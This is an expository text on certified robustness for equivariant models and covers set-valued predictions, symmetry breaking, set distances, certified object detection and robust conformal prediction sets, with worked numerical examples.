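For a molecule in the MD17 experiments, a full statement could read: "With 99% probability, moving the atoms by a combined ℓ2 distance of up to 2 femtometres, before or after any rotation, translation or reordering, changes the smoothed model's forces by at most δ per atom on average, once we undo the transformation." For the classifier that depends on direction, "every input within 20 degrees, at any brightness" fully describes the certified region, but "radius 0.34" does so only if the norm of the input is also given.

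## What should be guaranteed when the answer is itself a set?

Guarantees B and C cover a set of predictions, one for each transformed copy of the input, but each prediction may still be a single number or arrow. In other tasks, one input has several correct answers at once. For example, a pedestrian detector should return a box for each pedestrian in a photograph. Some equivariant tasks require a set because no single answer can respect the symmetry.

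### Two clouds that differ by a half turn

Suppose a model receives an unordered pair of points in the plane and must return a unit vector along the line through them. Consider the clouds {(1+e, 0), (−1, 0)} and {(1, 0), (−1−e, 0)}, where e is a small positive number. A half turn about the origin takes each cloud to the other. Moving each point by e also turns one cloud into the other, so the clouds are only about 1.41e apart. An equivariant model that returns v for the first cloud must return −v for the second, so its outputs are 2 apart however small e is.

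When e is zero, the clouds coincide and the half turn leaves the cloud unchanged. The arrow would then have to equal its own reverse, which is impossible for an arrow of length 1. The set {v, −v} has neither problem, since a half turn only swaps its members.

To allow such answers, let F(x) be a set and let g act on each of its members. The model is equivariant if F(gx) = gF(x), and its prediction is equivariant-robust if

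D(F(x), g⁻¹F(gx′)) ≤ δ for every g in G and every x′ with d_in(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where D is a distance between sets. For an exactly equivariant model, g cancels as before, so a classic certificate is enough.

The set answer also has a useful radius. To turn the axis of {(1, 0), (−1, 0)} by more than 10 degrees, an attacker must move the points by a combined distance of at least 0.25. But the set is appropriate only if the task is to find an axis. If the task is to point towards the point farther from the origin, the first cloud has one correct answer, and returning {v, −v} discards the information the user wanted. The jump is then part of the task, so a good model should not be certified across it.

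### Certificates near symmetric inputs

The same limit applies near any input with a nontrivial stabiliser. Let z be an input that a group element s leaves unchanged, and let x be within r of z. If the action is isometric, sx is also within r of z, so x and sx are at most 2r apart. An equivariant model returns f(x) at x and s f(x) at sx. If these outputs differ by more than δ, no certificate at x with tolerance δ can have a radius of 2r or more. In the example, the nearest symmetric cloud is 0.71e away, so the radius must be below 1.41e.

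Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2023), in *Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks*, prove a related bound for an equivariant function with Lipschitz constant L:

‖g f(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ L ‖gx − x‖.

If the model may return arrows of any length, this limits the arrow's length in the example to 0.71Le, which is 0.007 when L = 1 and e = 0.01. Rescaling the arrow to length 1 brings the jump back.

Kaba and Ravanbakhsh also prove that, for a finite group acting linearly and faithfully on lists of real numbers, symmetric inputs have probability zero under any continuous distribution. They give three reasons why symmetric inputs still matter: graphs are discrete, real data such as crystals may favour symmetry, and ReLU layers can create symmetry inside a network by setting entries to zero. Certification adds a fourth reason, because inputs close to a symmetric one have nonzero probability.

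Networks can also introduce symmetry that the input lacks. Many networks for three-dimensional data sort their features by degree. Degree 1 features are arrows, and higher degrees can represent finer angular patterns. In *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks*, Lin, Cen and colleagues (2026) calculate which degrees preserve the orientation of flat, star-shaped structures. For a star with three equal arms, degree 1 features are zero, and degree 2 features stay the same when the star turns by any angle about its axis. Degree 3 features can record where the arms point, but degree 4 features alone cannot. A network that uses only degrees 1 and 2 may have a large certified radius because it cannot detect the arms' directions.

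### Breaking the symmetry

Sometimes a user needs only one of the possible answers. *Improving Equivariant Networks with Probabilistic Symmetry Breaking* (Lawrence, Portilheiro et al., 2025) gives the example of turning benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms, into dichlorobenzene by replacing two hydrogen atoms with chlorine. If the chlorine atoms are neighbours, there are six equally good positions for the pair. An equivariant network cannot choose among them because its output must keep the ring's sixfold symmetry.

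Kaba and Ravanbakhsh propose relaxed equivariance, which allows f(gx) to equal gs f(x) for some s in the stabiliser of x. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) relates this to set-valued answers, because choosing one member from each output set of an equivariant set-valued function gives a function that satisfies relaxed equivariance.

Such a function can fail equivariant-robustness even without a perturbation. If it returns (1, 0) for the cloud {(1, 0), (−1, 0)}, it returns the same arrow after a half turn, because the cloud has not changed. Undoing the half turn gives (−1, 0), an error of 2. Also minimising the error over the stabiliser of the clean input would correct this, but the stabiliser contains only the identity as soon as one point moves slightly outwards. A model could then have a certificate at the symmetric cloud and none right beside it, a problem that comparing whole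 sets avoids.

Lawrence and colleagues instead make the distribution of outputs equivariant. Their method, SymPE, draws a random group element from a set that reflects the input's symmetry, applies it to a learned vector, and adds the result to the input as a marker. For benzene, the marker picks one of six orientations, so an ordinary equivariant network can place the chlorine atoms. Each sample breaks the symmetry, but the six placements remain equally likely.

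SymPE reduced the error in reconstructing random graphs, at least 44% of which had a nontrivial symmetry, from 3.9% without symmetry breaking to 0.77%. Breaking the symmetry with random noise gave an error of 2.3%. In a second test, SymPE helped a model that generates molecules fit its data better, reducing the negative log-likelihood from 129.7 to 30.3. A version that marked only the atoms and not the bonds reached 128.8, so the bond markers account for nearly all of that gain.

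Later work has developed both approaches. *Equivariant Flow Matching for Symmetry-Breaking Bifurcation Problems* (2025) models the set of possible solutions as a distribution, for example the two directions in which a compressed beam may buckle. In *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks*, Vadgama (2025) reports that supplying a geometric reference frame consistently improves performance. A certificate for a model that uses such a frame would have to state whether an attacker can also change the frame.

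None of these methods comes with a robustness certificate, but adding Gaussian noise to the input could provide one for a sampled answer. If the model adds noise of standard deviation σ before it draws an answer, moving the input by r changes the probability of any outcome by at most 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1. With e = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the probability of any outcome differs between the two clouds by less than 6 percentage points. The certificate applies to the distribution of answers, so two runs on the same cloud may still return opposite arrows.

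### Measuring the distance between two sets

The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. It doesn't account for how many members lie close together. Suppose a detector places three pedestrians at 100, 104 and 300 pixels from the left edge of an image, and a perturbation changes these positions to 100, 300 and 304. The Hausdorff distance is only 4 pixels, even though one pedestrian has vanished and another has appeared 200 pixels away.

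A best matching pairs the members one to one. In this example, some pair must be at least 196 pixels apart, so the error shows up in the matching. The choice between the average and the largest distance still matters, because if one of 100 boxes moves by 200 pixels and the others don't move, the average is only 2 pixels.

| Distance | What it lets a model get away with |
|---|---|
| Hausdorff | Merging or duplicating answers that lie close together |
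| Best matching, average | One large error among many correct answers |
| Best matching, largest | No large error, but the sets must have equal size |
| One-sided: each old answer has a new one nearby | Any number of false additions |

For pedestrian detection, the one-sided distance may be appropriate if missing someone is much worse than braking for nothing. All four distances stay the same when an isometric group element acts on both sets, so they suit equivariant models. None of them penalises a model that always returns the same large set, such as every possible direction, so the size of the sets has to be reported as well.

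### Certified object detection

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a certified defence for object detectors that works with any model and needs no retraining. The method reduces detection to predicting numbers and smooths these with the median, which protects against ℓ2 perturbations.

The reduction has to turn an unordered set of boxes into a list of numbers. Sorting the boxes from left to right is a natural choice, but a single false box can then shift the whole list. Suppose the detector always finds pedestrians at 100 and 300 pixels, and also reports a false one at 20 pixels on 40% of noisy copies. The medians of the first two entries are 100 and 300. If a perturbation raises the share of false detections to 60%, the medians become 20, 100 and 300. An entry-by-entry comparison would conclude that the first box moved by 80 pixels and the second by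 200, although the set still contains both pedestrians and has only gained one box.

Sorting can also break the symmetry. After a quarter turn of the image, sorting from left to right orders the boxes by their original vertical position, so the medians may combine different boxes. Centre smoothing would not need an order, because it requires only a distance between outputs. The largest distance between paired boxes in the best matching would work if we capped it at some value and assigned that value to any two sets of different sizes. Centre smoothing would then be equivariant to quarter turns if the detector is.

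Other angles are a problem because the sides of the boxes are usually parallel to the edges of the image. A square box of side 1 turned by 45 degrees needs an upright box of side 1.41 to enclose it. Turning that box back and enclosing it again gives a box of side 2 instead of the original box, so enclosing boxes this way is not a group action. An equivariant-robustness certificate for all angles would therefore need boxes that can tilt.

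### Conformal prediction sets

The certificates described so far compare a model's predictions with each other. Conformal prediction instead returns a set guaranteed to contain the correct answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

The method requires a trained model, a score for each possible label, such as the probability the model assigns to it, and labelled examples that were not used for training. With 99 such examples, we compute the score of each example's true label and take the tenth lowest as the threshold q. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label with a score of at least q. If q is 0.15 and the scores are 0.60 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.07 for fox, the set is {cat, dog}.

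The proof assumes that the 99 examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. If there are no ties, the true label's score on the new input is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It falls below q only if it has one of the ten lowest ranks, so the set contains the true label with probability 90%. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, though a worse model usually produces larger sets. The guarantee is marginal, so it may fail for a particular class or input.

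An attack breaks exchangeability. In the experiments of Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, small perturbations reduced the coverage of ordinary prediction sets on CIFAR-10 to nearly zero. (Coverage is the share of inputs whose set contains the true label.)

### Keeping the true label in the set

Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee for perturbations of size up to r. It includes a label if any input within r of the received one could have a score of at least q for that label. The clean input is within r, and its true label scores at least q with probability 90%, so with the same probability the set contains the true label for every allowed perturbation.

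An attacker can change the set by adding or removing wrong labels without violating the guarantee. Conversely, a set that never changes need not contain the true label.

Randomized smoothing provides the bound on the scores, an approach Gendler and colleagues introduced in 2022 with a method called RSCP. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) explains that RSCP averages the score over noisy copies of the input and applies Φ⁻¹ to the result, which gives a score with Lipschitz constant 1/σ. The threshold therefore has to move by r/σ. If q is 0.15 for the averaged scores and r is half of σ, the threshold falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.15) − 0.5) = 0.062, which adds fox to the set in the example.

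RSCP did not account for sampling error in the averaged scores. When corrected for this error, it often returns every label, which guarantees coverage but is useless. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) obtained smaller sets with CAS, a method that uses the whole distribution of noisy scores. But Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that corrected CAS still returned all 1,000 labels on ImageNet with 2,000 samples and a target coverage of 90%.

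Their own method, BinCP, records whether each noisy score reaches a threshold τ. They choose τ so that, for 90% of the calibration examples, the true label's score reaches it in at least 60% of noisy copies. If r is half of σ, a perturbation can reduce a share of 60% to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − 0.5) ≈ 40%. The robust set therefore includes every label whose score reaches τ in at least 40% of noisy copies, apart from a correction for sampling error. This calculation is the same for every input, so it only needs to be done once, and about 150 samples per input are enough to produce small sets on CIFAR-10.

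*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) needs only one noisy copy of each input. It certifies the coverage probability instead of the individual scores. To guarantee 90% coverage when r is half of σ, it calibrates for Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + 0.5) = 96.3% coverage. Its sets were about as large as those of BinCP with 64 to 128 samples. For 5,000 ImageNet images and a large model, the single-copy method took under 3 minutes, while BinCP with 128 samples would take almost 6 hours.

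The saving weakens the guarantee, which holds only on average over the random noise. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can break the guarantee, and the sets vary more from run to run.

Some methods do not use smoothing. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) bounds the scores with neural network verifiers. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.02 on CIFAR-10, BinCP's sets were half as large as this method's. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) aims only to cover most randomly drawn perturbations instead of the worst one.

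BinCP also produced smaller sets than CAS on the citation network Cora-ML, using sparsity-aware noise. However, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski point out that the test nodes were already part of the graph during training, so a model could be perfectly robust by memorising the clean graph. They leave unsolved the more realistic case in which the test nodes are new.

When the answer is a set, such as all the pedestrian pixels in an image, covering one correct label is not enough. Conformal risk control limits the average share of the set that a prediction misses. Zargarbashi and colleagues applied a robust version to street scenes, marking the pixels that might show a pedestrian. They aimed to miss at most 15% of pedestrian pixels on average under perturbations of up to 0.06. The robust mask missed 11%, but it covered 25% of the image, although pedestrians occupied only 1.6%. The ordinary mask covered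 19%.

### Prediction sets that transform with the input

Suppose the score is invariant when the group acts on both the input and the answer, so that s(gx, gy) = s(x, y). Then gy is in the prediction set C(gx) exactly when y is in C(x), so C(gx) = gC(x). For a force predictor, the score could be the negative distance between a candidate force and an equivariant network's prediction. The prediction set is then a ball around the predicted force that rotates with the molecule.

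Robust coverage now extends to every transformed input. Let y be the correct answer for the clean input x. If y is in C(x′) for every x′ within the budget, then gy is in gC(x′) = C(gx′) for every g as well. This step is exact, so the probability stays at 90% for all rotations together. The calibration examples may all be upright. (For the single-copy method, the noise must also be equivariant, and the guarantee for each transformed input still holds on average over the noise.)

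Other conformal methods use symmetry as an assumption about the data. Exchangeability is itself a symmetry, since it means reordering the examples doesn't change their joint distribution. *SymmPI* (2023) replaces reorderings with other groups, such as the renumberings that leave a network's structure unchanged. *Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group Symmetries* (2026) builds on this framework, which includes ordinary conformal prediction as a special case.

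*CP²* (2025) combines conformal prediction with canonical forms to handle geometric transformations. *eCP* (2026) averages a pretrained model's scores over the group to make them symmetric, and guarantees coverage when the data distribution is invariant. Averaging makes the scores less variable but does not necessarily shrink the prediction sets, because the worst-scoring calibration examples determine the threshold. If the average is exact, the scores are invariant, so a robust version would also cover all transformed inputs.

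Robust sets with invariant scores also adapt to nearly symmetric inputs. For the two clouds at the start, suppose the ordinary prediction set for the first is a narrow range of directions around v. By equivariance, the set for the second is the same range around −v. If the budget is at least 1.41e, the second cloud could be the clean input behind the first, so the robust set for the first must contain both ranges. If a cloud's two ends differ clearly, its robust set at the same budget need not include the opposite direction.
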